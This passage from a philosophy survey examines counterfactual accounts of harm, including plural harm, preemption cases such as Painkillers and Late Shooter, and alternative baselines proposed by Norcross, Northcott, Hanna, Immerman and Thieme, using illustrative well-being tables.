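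Feit wanted to count all three shots as harming Z together. His principle of General Plural Harm uses the fact that every shot belongs to some minimal pair, while the song belongs to none. Under this principle, a group harms a person if and only if it meets the two conditions of the minimal account or is made up entirely of groups that do. The three shots qualify because they are made up of three such pairs.

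Carlson and colleagues doubt that the three gunmen together should count as harming Z, since two shots were enough to kill Z. The minimal account still includes every gunman, because each belongs to two harmful pairs. Another problem with Feit's principle is that any two harms to the same person combine into a further harm. In Jedenheim Edling's example, a man shuts a door on his finger as a child and gets a parking ticket as an adult, and on Feit's principle the two events harm him together. Feit noticed this and thought that a full theory would say *when* events harm someone, which would let it treat the injury and the ticket as separate harms.

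He also refined the principle to allow for degrees of harm. A case called Torturers gives a reason to do so. X and Y each press a button, and the victim feels 100 units of pain. X's button alone would have caused the same amount, and Y's alone would have caused 75 units. Without X's act, the pain would have been 25 units less, so X's act harms the victim by itself. The pair is therefore not minimal, so Y's act harms nobody, either alone or together with X's. The CCA attributes 25 units of pain to X's act, and neither the minimal account nor General Plural Harm attributes the other 75 to anything.

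Feit's quantified version tests each amount of harm separately. A group of acts harms a person to degree *n* if she would have been better off by *n* without it and the same is not true of any smaller group within it. A group also harms her to degree *n* if it is made up of groups that each harm her to that degree. In Torturers, the victim would have been spared all 100 units only if neither act had occurred, so the two acts together harm him to degree 100.

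### Acts that depend on each other

Jedenheim Edling thinks Feit's principle goes wrong when one harmful act would not have happened without the other. In his main example, taken from Norcross, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully. The poison tastes bitter, so the man goes to a soda machine, where Y, who has been waiting for someone to practice on, shoots him dead. If X had not poisoned him, he would not have gone to the machine, and he would have lived.

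X's act therefore harms him even on the CCA. Y's act does not, since without it the poison would have killed him. The two acts do not form a minimal group, because removing the poisoning is enough to save him. General Plural Harm therefore implies that Y's shot neither harms the man nor belongs with the poisoning to a group that harms him. But if the man had already been thirsty and would have gone to the machine anyway, either act would have killed him without the other, and the pair would count as harmful. It is hard to believe that Y's part in the harm depends on whether the poison made the man thirsty.

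Jedenheim Edling's New Plural Harm changes the second condition. The test for each event is now whether the person would have been better off if it had occurred without the others, rather than whether removing part of the group would have been enough. The man dies if he is poisoned but not shot, and also if he is shot but not poisoned, even though the shot would not in fact have happened without the poison. The pair therefore counts as harmful. Like Feit, Jedenheim Edling also counts groups made up of such groups.

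Feit suggested a similar change for cases in which the backup never acts. In Norcross's case, a coach chokes a philosopher whom he would otherwise have dismembered, so there is no second attack to pair with the choking. Feit paired it instead with the coach's rage, since the rage made it true that he would otherwise have done something worse. Johansson and Risberg replied that the pair fails however one describes the rage. If the coach would not have attacked at all without it, removing the rage alone would have saved the philosopher, so the pair is not minimal. If the rage only inclined him toward dismemberment, some other hostile state lay behind the attack, and removing the choking and the rage would have left that state in place, probably with results just as bad.

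On the first description, New Plural Harm includes the choking in a harmful pair with the rage. The choking would have been just as bad without the rage, and without the choking, the rage would have led to dismemberment. On the second description, one has to add the other hostile state to the group. The case of the assassin with a partner is easier for Feit because the shot and the backup come from different people. He can pair A's shot with B's resolve to fire if A does not. If both were missing, the dictator would live, but if only one were missing, he would still die.

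Feit ran into the problem with mental states again in 2022, when he used plural harm to defend the CCA against a different objection. Suppose you can press one of four buttons. Pressing the first would be very good for you, the second slightly less good, the third very bad and the fourth even worse. You press the second, and would otherwise have pressed the first, so on the CCA your act harms you. If you had pressed the third, you would otherwise have pressed the fourth, so that act would have benefited you. The harmful act leaves you far better off than the beneficial one would have.

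Feit answered that pressing the second button may also belong to a group of events that benefits you. In their reply, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg suppose that you chose between the first two buttons because they were on the left and you prefer to use your left hand. Without that preference, you would have pressed one of the bad buttons. The preference therefore benefits you by itself, and pressing the button adds nothing to it, just as the choking added nothing to the rage. They also doubt that such a group would help Feit even if he found one, because someone surprised that pressing the second button harms you will be almost as surprised after learning that it also belongs to a group that benefits you.

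### Painkillers

The most serious objection to Feit's 2015 principles is that they lead to a contradiction. In a case that Carlson and colleagues call Painkillers, Z takes two pills, A and B, for a terrible headache. Together, the pills cure the headache but give him mild heartburn. Either pill alone would have cured the headache without the heartburn, and Z would have taken each pill whether or not he took the other. The well-being levels below are illustrative.

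| What Z takes | Result | Well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Both pills (the actual case) | Heartburn | 8 |
| Only pill A | No pain | 10 |
| Only pill B | No pain | 10 |
| Neither pill | Headache | 0 |

Z would have been better off by 2 without pill A, so taking it harms him, and the same is true of pill B. General Plural Harm then implies that taking the two pills together also harms him, because taking each one does.

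We get an account of benefit by replacing "better off" with "worse off" in the definition. Z would have been worse off by 8 without either pill, and removing just one pill would not have made him worse off, so the pair meets both conditions for a benefit. The pair is then both harmful and beneficial overall for the same person, which Carlson and colleagues regard as conceptually impossible.

New Plural Harm has the same problem, because it combines harms in the same way. The problem also affects Feit's quantified version, which implies that the two pills together harm Z to degree 2 and benefit him to degree 8. If one pill had caused slightly more of the heartburn than the other, the pair would no longer count as a harm on this version, since it combines only harms of equal degree. Carlson and colleagues call this restriction arbitrary. Making harm relative to a time does not help either,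 because both pills can have their bad effects at the same time.

Feit could avoid the contradiction by denying that benefit mirrors harm, but he shows no sign of wanting to. In *Bad Things* (2023), he describes harm and benefit as opposite ends of a single continuum. Carlson and colleagues argue that giving up the parallel would be arbitrary, since the CCA is as plausible for benefit as for harm. The theory would also still have an odd implication. If we use "anti-harm" for whatever mirrors harm, a pair of events could be both a harm and an anti-harm, although no single event could be.

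An anonymous reviewer suggested a better reply to Carlson and colleagues, which adds a clause to General Plural Harm. Under this clause, a group of events harms a person only if she would have been better off had none of them occurred. Z would have been worse off with neither pill, so taking the two pills no longer counts as a harm. With a matching clause for benefit, the contradiction can never arise, because nobody can be both better off and worse off without the same events.

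Carlson and colleagues reject the clause because of a case they call Three Injectors. Z is dying of a snake bite, and X, Y and U each inject him with an antidote at the same moment. One dose cures, but two or more kill, so Z dies. Each pair of injections harms him, since without those two he would have received a single dose and recovered. But with no injections the snake bite would have killed him, so under the new clause the three injections together do not harm him. Carlson and colleagues think it would be very implausible to say this while counting all three shots in Three Shooters as harmful.

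This objection seems weaker than the one the clause was meant to answer. Z would have lived without the three shots but would have died without the three injections. Someone who believes that harming people means making them worse off should expect that difference to matter. She can say that any two of the injections harmed Z, and that all three together left him no worse off than if nobody had tried to help.

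The reviewer also suggested that taking *both* pills harms Z while taking *at least one* benefits him. That sounds right, but "taking at least one pill" refers to a state of affairs, not a particular event. If such states of affairs can harm people, we no longer need plural harm in Two Shooters, because we can say that being shot by at least one of the gunmen harmed Z.

Painkillers refutes the 2015 principles as Feit stated them, but it does not refute General Plural Harm with the added clause or the Minimal Plurality Account, on which each pill harms Z and the pair only benefits him. In *Bad Things*, Feit calls his new account, CCA with Plural Harm, "substantially different" from the one he defended in 2015. The new account also covers the degree of a harm and the times at which it occurs, and he describes it as a very good approximation to the truth. Painkillers is a problem for this account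 only if it still combines harms without requiring that the person would have been better off without all of them.

### Deadly Mixture

Feit's followers might return to the Minimal Plurality Account, which avoids the contradiction, but Carlson and colleagues argue that it fails in one of the clearest cases of harming together. In Deadly Mixture, X injects Z with one substance and Y independently injects Z with another. Neither substance is toxic alone, but the mixture kills Z.

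As with the two bullets that are fatal only in combination, removing just one injection would have been enough to spare Z. The account therefore implies that each injection harms him but that the two together do not. Yet neither substance would have done anything to him without the other, so if any two events harm a person together, these two should.

Jedenheim Edling discusses a similar case, in which a man dies if two people each press a button. He thinks a defender of a minimal account can reply that we confuse the pair of acts with its members. Each act harms the man, but it doesn't follow that the pair does. The account also treats the pair and its members differently in Two Shooters, where the pair harms the victim but neither act does so alone. He adds that this reply would be useless if one of the acts belonged to no harmful group on the account, but each act belongs to one.

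Carlson and colleagues answer that the reply leaves out what is special about Deadly Mixture, where the two substances do their damage only by combining. If a mosquito bites Z and somebody insults him, each event also harms him, but the two are unrelated. The minimal account treats both cases alike. That objection stands, but it concerns only whether the injections do harm *together*. The account still implies that X harmed Z and that Y harmed Z, and a court or a doctor would probably want to know little more.

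General Plural Harm does count the two injections as a harmful pair, but for a reason unrelated to the mixture. It combines any two harms to the same person, so it also implies that the bite and the insult harm Z together. Separating harms by time, as Feit proposes for the finger and the parking ticket, would not avoid this result if the bite and the insult hurt at the same moment.

The next table compares the four principles. Each entry says whether all the events listed harm the victim together.

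| Case and events | Minimal Plurality Account | General Plural Harm | General Plural Harm with the added clause | New Plural Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Shooters: both shots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three Shooters: all three shots | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poison and soda machine: the poisoning and the shot | No | No | No | Yes |
| Painkillers: both pills | No, they benefit him | Yes, and they also benefit him | No, they benefit him | Yes, and they also benefit him |
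| Three Injectors: all three injections | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deadly Mixture: both injections | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The version with the added clause handles these cases best. It clearly fails only in the case of the man at the soda machine. Adding the same clause to New Plural Harm would presumably solve its problem with Painkillers. The remaining objection applies to all four principles.

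### Late Shooter

X shoots Z dead. Y then fires at the corpse and hits it. If X had not fired, Y would still have done so, and his shot would have killed Z. Carlson and colleagues call this case Late Shooter. Without either shot Z would have lived, and removing just one of them would not have saved him. All four principles therefore imply that the two shots harm Z together. But when Y fires, Z is already dead, and nothing Y does can make his life go any worse. (Carlson and colleagues set aside the question of whether people can suffer harm after death, since we can stipulate that Y's shot frustrates none of Z's desires.)

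The case has the same structure as Batman's, though it may look contrived. The cannonball belongs to the harmful pair only because it would otherwise have killed Batman. Every theory of plural harm considered so far handles late preemption this way.

New Plural Harm can even count warming a corpse as part of a harmful pair, which is stranger still. Suppose that X shoots Z dead, somebody freezes the body at −30 degrees, and Y later warms it to −29. If neither the shooting nor the warming had occurred, Z would have been alive and well. If only the shooting had occurred, he would have been dead. If only the warming had occurred, he would also have been dead, because in the nearest world where Y warms his frozen corpse but X did not shoot him, something else killed him. New Plural Harm therefore counts the shooting and the warming as a harmful pair. The Minimal Plurality Account and General Plural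 Harm do not, assuming that Y would not have been warming a corpse if X had not shot Z. Jedenheim Edling's revision counts this pair as harmful because it ignores how one act depends on the other, the same feature that let him include the gunman at the soda machine.

A defender can reply that saying an act belongs to a harmful group does not criticize the act. Jedenheim Edling accepts that an act can benefit someone and still belong to a group that harms him. In one of his examples, X poisons a man, who begins to suffer, and Y saves him with an antidote that would have been fatal without the poison. Under New Plural Harm, the poisoning and the antidote are a harmful pair, and Jedenheim Edling sees little wrong with that result.

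This reply makes Late Shooter less of a problem, but it weakens the case for plural harm. Feit's theory was supposed to make it easier to accept the CCA's verdict that X's shot in Two Shooters did not harm Z, because the shot belongs to a pair that did. If a shot fired into a corpse can also belong to a group of acts that did harm, then belonging to one is not much of a substitute for having harmed Z. Feit may not need a substitute for moral purposes. According to the abstract of his book in the University at Buffalo's *Oxford University Press to publish book by Neil Feit*, he argues that our reasons against harming others are relatively weak in themselves, and strong only when those people have a legitimate interest in what we do. That could explain why X acted wrongly, but it would explain this equally well if plural harm did not exist.

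Another option is to use Petersson's 2004 causal condition to limit the group to events that helped cause the damage. This would exclude Y's shot at the corpse, the cannonball and the warming of the body. But in Late Shooter it would leave only X's shot, and removing that shot alone would not have made Z better off, because Y would then have killed him. Including Y's shot in the group therefore implies that Y helped to harm Z by shooting his corpse, while excluding it implies that nobody harmed Z.

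Defenders of plural harm could respond by removing both shots to test whether Z ended up worse off, but counting only the shot that caused his death as harming him. Then X harmed Z and Y did not, which is what nearly everyone wants to say. But this contradicts the CCA, which plural harm was supposed to leave intact, because X's shot alone would harm Z even though he would have been no better off without it.

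## Changing what the act is compared with

Nearly everyone would like to say that a single act can harm a victim who would have been no better off without it. If they are right, harm might still be comparative, provided we compare the act with something other than what would have happened without it. Several philosophers have proposed other comparisons, and they often test them on a case from Norcross's *Harming In Context* (2005), in which a coach chokes a philosopher he would otherwise have dismembered.

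In a case Hanna calls Dark Knight, the coach Bobby Knight chokes a philosopher, Phil, over what he takes to be a slight. He partially crushes Phil's windpipe and permanently damages his voice box, and he stops at choking only because he applies what he learned in anger management. The well-being levels below are illustrative.

| What Knight does | Phil's well-being |
|---|---|
| Leaves Phil alone | 10 |
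| Chokes Phil (the actual case) | 4 |
| Dismembers Phil (what he would otherwise have done) | 1 |

The CCA compares 4 with 1 and implies that the choking benefited Phil. Bradley objected that a man could then make his violent acts beneficial just by becoming "a rage-filled lunatic who would otherwise have done much worse things." *Gene Editing, Identity and Benefit* (Douglas and Devolder 2022) gives a version from reproductive medicine. Two sadistic parents plan to edit an embryo so that their child will have a severe disease, but restrain themselves and give her mild hay fever instead. On the CCA, the editing seems to benefit her.

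Neither case involves a second attacker. Phil would have been fine if Knight had left him alone, so someone who thinks of harm as a comparison needs only a good reason to compare the choking with being left alone (10) instead of being dismembered (1). Hanna adds that the case is a problem for the CCA only if Knight could have left Phil alone. He imagines a man who is turning into the Hulk and can avoid smashing you only by locking you in a basement, out of his sight. The man roughs you up while doing this, but Hanna thinks he still benefits you. If rage had overcome Knight in the same way, and he could have avoided dismembering Phil only by choking him, the CCA's verdict would be right. Hanna therefore stipulates that Knight chokes Phil freely and would have dismembered him freely.

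### Context and contrast

Hanna reports Norcross's rule as follows: an act harms a person if and only if she is worse off as a result than she would have been had the agent performed the *appropriate alternative*. Which alternative is appropriate depends on which ones the conversation makes salient. If we are discussing whether Knight should go to jail, the appropriate alternative is presumably leaving Phil alone, so we compare 4 with 10 and the choking harmed him. If Knight's therapist is reviewing his progress, the appropriate alternative may be dismembering Phil, in which case the choking benefited him. Klocksiem similarly thinks that "if Knight had not choked Phil" can pick out different possibilities in different conversations.

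Immerman objects that the choking seems to harm Phil even in a conversation that ought to favor the verdict that it doesn't. Anyone who tells the story says that Knight would otherwise have dismembered Phil, and listeners still think that Knight harmed him. Klocksiem cannot easily explain this, because he is explicit about what makes an alternative salient. If dismemberment is the appropriate alternative when somebody tells the story, Norcross's rule gives the wrong verdict, and if it isn't, Norcross has to explain why not. He wrote that he had neither the time nor the inclination to say in detail how context selects the alternative. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, finds it difficult to specify how context does this.

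A contextualist can reply that mentioning an outcome does not make it the standard of comparison. A judge who hears that a burglar would otherwise have burned the house down will still compare the burglary with no burglary. That seems right, but the judge is then relying on a norm about how people should treat each other's houses. If such norms determine what an act is compared with, a theory of harm should specify them.

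Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, makes the alternative part of the definition. For him, harm always involves two contrasts, one with the cause and one with its effect. An event c harms a person just in case:

- c rather than c* causes outcome e rather than e*; and
- e leaves her worse off than e* would have.

Northcott understands causation counterfactually, so the first condition amounts to saying that if c* had happened instead, e* would have followed. Let c be the choking and e a life at level 4. If c* is leaving Phil alone, e* is a life at level 10 and the choking harmed him. If c* is dismembering him, e* is a life at level 1 and it did not. On this view there is no further fact about whether the choking harmed Phil, any more than there is a fact about whether Chicago is to the north until somebody says north of what. Northcott's own example is Socrates, who came to no harm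 by sipping his hemlock rather than guzzling it but did come to harm by sipping hemlock rather than wine. (Bontly also uses contrasts, in an account that treats harming as a kind of causing.)

The best argument for contrasts comes from cases that don't involve preemption. A friend who agreed to look after your plants forgets to water them, and they die. They would have lived if your friend had watered them, but also if the Queen of England had, so a but-for test treats the two alike. Northcott argues that norms make your friend's watering the plants a salient contrast to what happened, whereas nobody expected the Queen to water them.

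In another of his examples, an assassin's captain yells "fire!", and the intended victim ducks and survives. Suppose the captain yelled because he was running out of time, as a surge in the crowd was about to carry her to safety. Compared with staying silent, the yell did not save her, because she would have survived anyway. But suppose instead that the captain had plenty of time and had arranged to signal by raising a finger. Compared with that silent signal, which would have gotten her killed, the yell did save her.

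Immerman, like Bradley before him, objects that on a contrastive account almost every act is both a harm and a benefit. Giving a poor man $100 harms him compared with giving him $200, and murdering someone gruesomely benefits him compared with murdering him even more gruesomely. Northcott answers that anyone who asks whether a person was harmed already has particular contrasts in mind. He thinks "The gift harmed him" sounds absurd because it ignores the contrast fixed by the conversation, and that once the contrasts are fixed, the answer is as objective as any other counterfactual. This explains why such sentences sound wrong, but it relies on context in the same way as Norcross's rule. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that a kind of contrastivism avoids Norcross's difficulty about the appropriate alternative. It can do so because it does not require the choice between 10 and 1 that Dark Knight seemed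 to call for.

### Harm as a reason for action

Immerman's other complaint about contextualism is that harm is supposed to matter in ethics, but it is doubtful that what we ought to do depends on what we happen to be talking about. Norcross accepts much of this, holding that judgments of harm make no distinctive contribution to reasons for action. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, points out that this is not quite the same as calling harm irrelevant. On Norcross's view, facts about harm are facts about how the outcomes of different acts compare, and a consequentialist can take account of 10, 4 and 1 directly without using the word "harm". *Some Acts Really Harm* describes the result more bluntly as the view that no acts really harm.

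If whether an act is harmful depends on the chosen contrast, how much this matters depends on one's ethical theory. A consequentialist can rank acts by their outcomes without the concept of harm, and so loses only a convenient word. But a doctor who has promised to do no harm needs to know what she has promised before any conversation supplies a contrast. If she may choose the contrast herself, she can keep the promise whatever she does by comparing her act with something worse.

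The CCA also has trouble with self-interested reasons. Carlson proposes a principle that any account of harm should satisfy: you have a self-interested reason to do one act rather than another if the first would benefit you and the second would not, or if the second would harm you and the first would not. He then describes a darts game in which hitting board 1 wins $1,000, hitting the thin ring around it wins $1,200, hitting board 2 wins $100, and missing everything wins nothing. You are not good enough to hit the ring on purpose. Suppose that if you hit board 1, you would otherwise have hit the ring, and that if you hit board 2, you would otherwise have missed everything. The CCA then implies that hitting board 1 harms you and hitting board 2 benefits you. By Carlson's principle, you would therefore have a self-interested reason to hit board 2 rather than board 1, but you have no such reason.

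The best available option is one baseline that satisfies Carlson's principle. On the Maximizing Account, which he takes from Melinda Roberts, an act harms a person if and only if the agent could have done something else that would have left that person better off. Knight could have left Phil alone, so the choking harmed Phil. In the darts game, hitting board 1 is the best you can deliberately do, so it benefits you and hitting board 2 harms you. The problem is that, on this account, the $100 gift harms the poor man in every conversation, as long as the donor could have given him $200.

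Carlson argues that appealing to context or contrast doesn't answer his objection to the CCA, though he is more tentative about contrast. A contrastivist could say that reasons are contrastive too, so that Knight had a reason to choke Phil rather than dismember him and a stronger reason to leave him alone rather than choke him. All of that is true and probably enough for deciding what to do, but it isn't enough for a rule against harming people, because such a rule has to apply to the choking itself.

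### What the agent was trying to do

Hanna keeps the CCA for heart attacks and other mere events but proposes a different rule for free acts. An agent's free act harms a person overall if and only if that person would have been better off had the agent not freely performed an act *of that type*. Choking Phil and dismembering him are both ways of hurting him, done for the same reasons, so Hanna excludes both from the comparison. Because Knight acted freely, he could have refrained from trying to hurt Phil at all. Phil would then have been at 10, so the choking harmed him.

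To apply the rule, we need to know which type an act belongs to. Hanna first considers letting every intention behind the act count as a type. But Knight also intended to restrain himself, and if he had not performed an act of restraint, Phil would have been at 1. The choking would then be harmful as an attempt to hurt Phil and beneficial as an act of restraint, which is a contradiction. Hanna therefore counts only *fundamental* intentions, those with motivational priority over the others. Knight's intention to hurt Phil explains what he did, what he would otherwise have done, and why he restrained himself only up to a point, while his intention to restrain himself doesn't explain all of that.

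Eric Vogelstein suggested a case in which the two acts have different fundamental intentions. Knight wants to steal Phil's life savings and knows that he will refrain only if he kicks Phil first, because he will then feel sorry for Phil. So he kicks Phil to stop himself from stealing. Otherwise he would have stolen the money to get rich, and Phil would have been worse off. Hanna thinks the story can be filled in two ways. If Knight cannot control what he will do later, the kick benefits Phil, just as it would if it stopped some other thief. But if Knight is just unwilling to give up the theft unless he gets to kick Phil, his fundamental intention is to steal from Phil *or* kick him, and without any act of that type Phil would have been fine.

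Immerman develops the objection with a case in which Knight has the delusion that clobbering people with a baseball bat makes them better people. If Knight had not been trying to hurt Phil, he would have tried to improve him with the bat, which would have been even worse than the choking. Hanna's rule compares the choking with the clobbering and implies that Knight did not harm Phil. Hanna might reply that Knight lacks control in some important way, as he suspects agents do whenever the fundamental intentions really differ, but a false belief about baseball bats is not a loss of control. It is also implausible that Knight's fundamental intention was either to hurt Phil or to improve him, and the only reason to attribute that intention to him would be to get the right verdict.

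Immerman's objections to the contextualists and to Hanna have the same form. Leaving Phil alone was one of Knight's options, yet each view's rule can still compare the choking with something worse. Immerman credits Johansson and Risberg's *The preemption problem* (2019) with similar criticisms of both views. They reviewed the recent attempts to modify the CCA and concluded that none work. In a passage Immerman quotes, they add that the problem keeps returning even in accounts designed to avoid it.

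Thieme's diagnosis in *Actualism and Joint Harm* (2025) fits this pattern. When evaluating an act, the leading accounts of harm hold fixed what else the agent would freely choose to do. This assumption, known as actualism, lets Knight's own willingness to do worse count in his favor. Thieme argues that a theory of harm should drop it.

### Doing nothing

Immerman's own proposal drops it in the simplest way. On his "worse than nothing" account, you harm someone just in case you leave her worse off than if you had done nothing to her at all. If Knight had done nothing to Phil, Phil would have been at 10, so the choking harmed him, and it does not matter whether Knight would have turned to dismemberment or a baseball bat. (The definition that Richens and colleagues wrote for AI systems also measures an act against a chosen default action.)

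Immerman's account also avoids the CCA's opposite mistake of counting a harmless act as harmful. Suppose you cheer up a sad friend with kind words, but would otherwise have taken her out for a meal, which would have cheered her up even more. On the CCA, your words harmed her, but on Immerman's account they did not, because she would have been sadder if you had done nothing.

Neglect is a harder case for Immerman. If Bob adopts a dog and then ignores it, the dog is no worse off than if Bob had done nothing, because ignoring the dog is doing nothing. Immerman accepts that Bob fails to benefit the dog but does not harm it. He adds that failing to benefit can be much worse than harming. For example, letting a child drown because you don't care is far worse than accidentally stepping on a stranger's foot.

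Johansson and Risberg (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, raise what looks like a decisive objection to Immerman's account. Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. The kick causes very intense pain and the song fairly intense pleasure. If Alexander had not sung, he would still have kicked Brian. Suppose the kick counts as −8 and the song as +5, where 0 is how Brian would have been if Alexander had done nothing to him. Brian ends up at −3, which is below 0, so Immerman's account implies that the *singing* harmed him. With a softer kick (−5) and a nicer song (+8), Brian ends up at +3, and the account implies that the kick did not harm him. The CCA gets both versions right because the comparison it uses removes only one act and leaves the other in place.

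Johansson and Risberg consider several repairs:

- Alexander might have performed only one act, singing-while-kicking. But then nobody could say that he did one thing that harmed Brian and another that didn't, which is obviously what happened.
- The account might apply to Alexander's total effect on Brian. That may well be true, but the debate is about which events harm people, and this version no longer tells us.
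- We might imagine that Alexander does not sing and does nothing *instead* of singing. But suppose he is showing off his ability to do two things at once and has no interest in doing only one. Without the song or a substitute, he would not have kicked Brian either, so the singing again counts as a harm.
- We might compare a world where Alexander only sings with a world where he does nothing. This gives the right result for the song but fails when two acts depend on each other. Suppose a woman receives injections of two chemicals at once. Either would cause enormous pain alone, but together they cause enormous pleasure. On this version each injection harmed her, although she felt nothing but pleasure.

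Johansson and Risberg's earlier objections to Immerman were less successful, as they now partly concede. In one, Phil asks Knight the way to the library and Knight chokes him. If Knight had not choked him, he would have given Phil the right directions. If Knight had done nothing at all, Phil would have walked into the wrong building, where Knight's equally aggressive brother Billy would have choked him. Immerman's account implies that Knight did not harm Phil. Johansson and Risberg still find this fairly implausible, but they admit that it is defensible because Phil was already on his way to Billy. The same defence is not available in the song case, because Brian was not on his way to anything.

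The two versions of the song case show that a baseline must remove the other ways the agent would have hurt the victim without removing unrelated things the agent actually did. Hanna's rule does better here, at least if Alexander sings to please Brian and kicks him for some other reason. If Alexander had not acted to please him, Brian would still have been kicked and been at −8, so the song benefited him. But the rule seems to fail if Alexander does both to show off. The song and the kick then share a fundamental intention, and removing every act with that intention removes both.

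### The alternatives that matter to the victim

Fred Feldman suggested a different way to reach the right baseline. Even if Knight's *choking* Phil prevented something worse, his *attacking* Phil did not, because Knight would have left Phil in peace if he had not attacked him in any way. The CCA therefore implies that the attack harmed Phil but the choking did not. Immerman replies that we also want to say the choking harmed Phil. This is hard to dispute, since the choking crushed his windpipe.

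Thieme's *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* builds on Feldman's idea but lets the choking inherit the verdict on the attack. To find the alternatives that are relevant to the person's interests, we go through these steps:

1. List the outcomes that the agent's available acts could bring about.
2. Ask whether each outcome is close enough to the best one to be worth wanting for the person. It is if she fares more as she does in the best outcome than as she does in the worst. Lifetime well-being matters most here, but particular pains and pleasures also count, and so does whether her life gets better or worse over time.
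3. Divide the agent's acts into two broad alternatives, one leading to the outcomes worth wanting and the other to the rest.
4. Compare the two broad alternatives as the CCA would. A specific act harms the person if it is a way of doing the worse one.

In Dark Knight, 4 is closer to 1 than to 10, so only being left alone is worth wanting for Phil. The broad alternatives are leaving him alone and choking-or-dismembering him. Phil would have been better off if Knight had neither choked nor dismembered him, so choking-or-dismembering harmed him. The choking harmed him because it was a way of choking-or-dismembering him. Thieme reasons the same way about Jill, who punches a rising movie star and ruins his career, but would otherwise have shot him dead.

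This account answers the complaint about reasons better than contextualism does. The test is always whether the person's life is close enough to the best available, regardless of the conversational context. Given some plausible assumptions about what is worth wanting, Thieme can prove that you have sufficient self-interested reason to do whatever would benefit you and not to do whatever would harm you.

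Anonymous reviewers questioned whether this standard is too low. Suppose a sick woman can take one of four drugs. The first would cure her and let her flourish, the second would give her a life barely worth living, and the other two would leave her with a life not worth living. She takes the second. Thieme is inclined to say that it benefits her and that she has sufficient reason to take it, though more reason to take the first. He allows that someone could set a higher standard and still accept the theory. He also admits that "close enough" is vague.

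A more serious difficulty arises when the injury is mild. Suppose the choking had only bruised Phil's neck and left him at 9. Since 9 is much closer to 10 than to 1, his life is worth wanting, and the broad alternatives become "leaving alone or choking" and "dismembering". The choking is a way of doing the better one, so it seems to benefit Phil. This holds even if Knight had no inclination to dismember him, because the first step lists everything he *could* have done. By this reasoning, a slap benefits its victim whenever the attacker could have killed him. Thieme accepts a verdict much like this about a fund manager who could have held her positions and kept her quality of life high. Instead she makes an investment that leaves her slightly worse off, and he says that it benefits her overall because two other investments would have ruined her. That verdict may be tolerable for an investment,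 but it is not for a slap. The CCA itself makes that mistake only if the attacker really would have done something worse.

### Second gunmen and heart attacks

The proposals do best when a single agent is responsible for every cause of the harm. In a case of Thieme's, Al Capone shoots the gangster Bugs Moran while stepping on a detonator that blows Moran up, and either act alone would have killed him. This is simultaneous overdetermination, with Capone responsible for both causes. Moran would have lived if Capone had done nothing to him, had not been trying to kill him, or had taken the broad alternative of neither shooting nor bombing him. The table applies each rule to the harder cases, assuming that X could not have stopped Y.

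| What the act is compared with | Dark Knight | Capone's shot | Two Shooters: X's shot | Batman's heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alternative that context makes appropriate (Norcross) | Harm in some contexts | Harm in some contexts | No harm | Not covered |
| A stated contrast (Northcott) | Harm rather than leaving Phil alone | Harm rather than leaving Moran alone | No harm | No harm |
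| No free act with the same fundamental intention (Hanna) | Harm | Harm | No harm | No overall harm |
| Doing nothing to the victim (Immerman) | Harm | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| The broad alternative relevant to the victim's interests (Thieme) | Harm | Harm | No harm | Not covered |

Nothing in the last two columns improves on the CCA, because Y's bullet kills Z whichever of X's options we compare the act with. The same problem arises in the case of the assassin whose partner stood ready.

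Hanna accepts these results. He thinks Batman's heart attack was harmful only in one respect, and that this is enough to explain why it seems harmful. If Batman had known that he was about to die either way, he would have had no reason to care whether the heart attack or the cannonball killed him, apart from the pain. Hanna counts the heart attack as harmful in one respect by appealing to plural harm, because the heart attack and the cannonball together deprived Batman of a good future. But this makes the cannonball harmful in one respect too, which is the difficulty in Late Shooter.

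Immerman defends his verdict by comparing two cases. In the first, you belong to a mafia gang and kill a politician, knowing that a man from a rival gang will kill him if you don't. In the second, you push a pedestrian out of the path of a drunk driver and into the path of another car, which kills her. Immerman thinks you neither harmed nor benefited the pedestrian, and he finds it hard to see how the politician's case could differ, since both people would have died anyway. You did mean to kill the politician, but that affects how much you are to blame rather than whether you harmed him. The comparison is therefore fairly good, though anyone sure that you harmed the politician may conclude that you harmed the pedestrian too.

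For killers who work together, Immerman would ask what would have happened if *none* of them had done anything to the victim. By this comparison, X and Y together harmed Z. He leaves open whether each act in a harmful set is itself harmful and how to divide the harm among the acts. Defenders of plural harm leave much the same questions open.

It is also not obvious what it would be for a natural event, such as a heart attack, to do nothing. Immerman suggests that an earthquake does nothing to you if it does not affect you in any way, and he recommends asking what we would say if a person had done the same thing. He also wonders whether we speak somewhat metaphorically when we say that earthquakes harm people. His suggestion works well enough for ordinary earthquakes, but it does not help with Batman, whom the cannonball would have killed if the heart attack had not affected him.

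Hanna restricts a new rule to acts and keeps the CCA for everything else. Carlson illustrates a problem with this restriction using a machine that tosses one of two coins. With coin 1 you win $2,000 on heads and $1,000 on tails. With coin 2 you lose $2,000 on heads and $1,000 on tails. Whichever coin the machine tosses, if it lands tails, it would otherwise have landed heads. On the CCA, tails on coin 1 therefore harms you and tails on coin 2 benefits you, although anyone would rather win $1,000 than lose it. If harm should fit our reasons for choosing acts, it should presumably also fit our reasons for preferring one event to another.

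Northcott instead questions the intuitions about backup causes. In one case, a fielder catches a baseball that was heading toward two astronauts on the moon but would soon have dropped to the ground anyway. Hardly anyone thinks the catch protected the astronauts. In another, a hotel guest returns an unused drink coupon, and the receptionist, who has plenty of others, gives it to a new guest, whose free drink makes him ill. People typically deny that returning the coupon harmed him. But when a loan shark breaks a shopkeeper's legs just before some hired thugs would have done it, people typically say that the loan shark harmed him. Northcott thinks that all three cases have the same structure and that framing affects our judgments. He claims only that it is too early to reject the counterfactual account, not that this saves it.

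In earlier work, Thieme left natural events and groups of agents for future research, expecting his account to extend to them. But in *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination*, Thieme (2025) argues that no version of the counterfactual account can meet a further challenge from these cases, because harm also depends on grounding, the relation between a fact and the more basic facts that make it true.

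## The view that harming is causing, not making a difference

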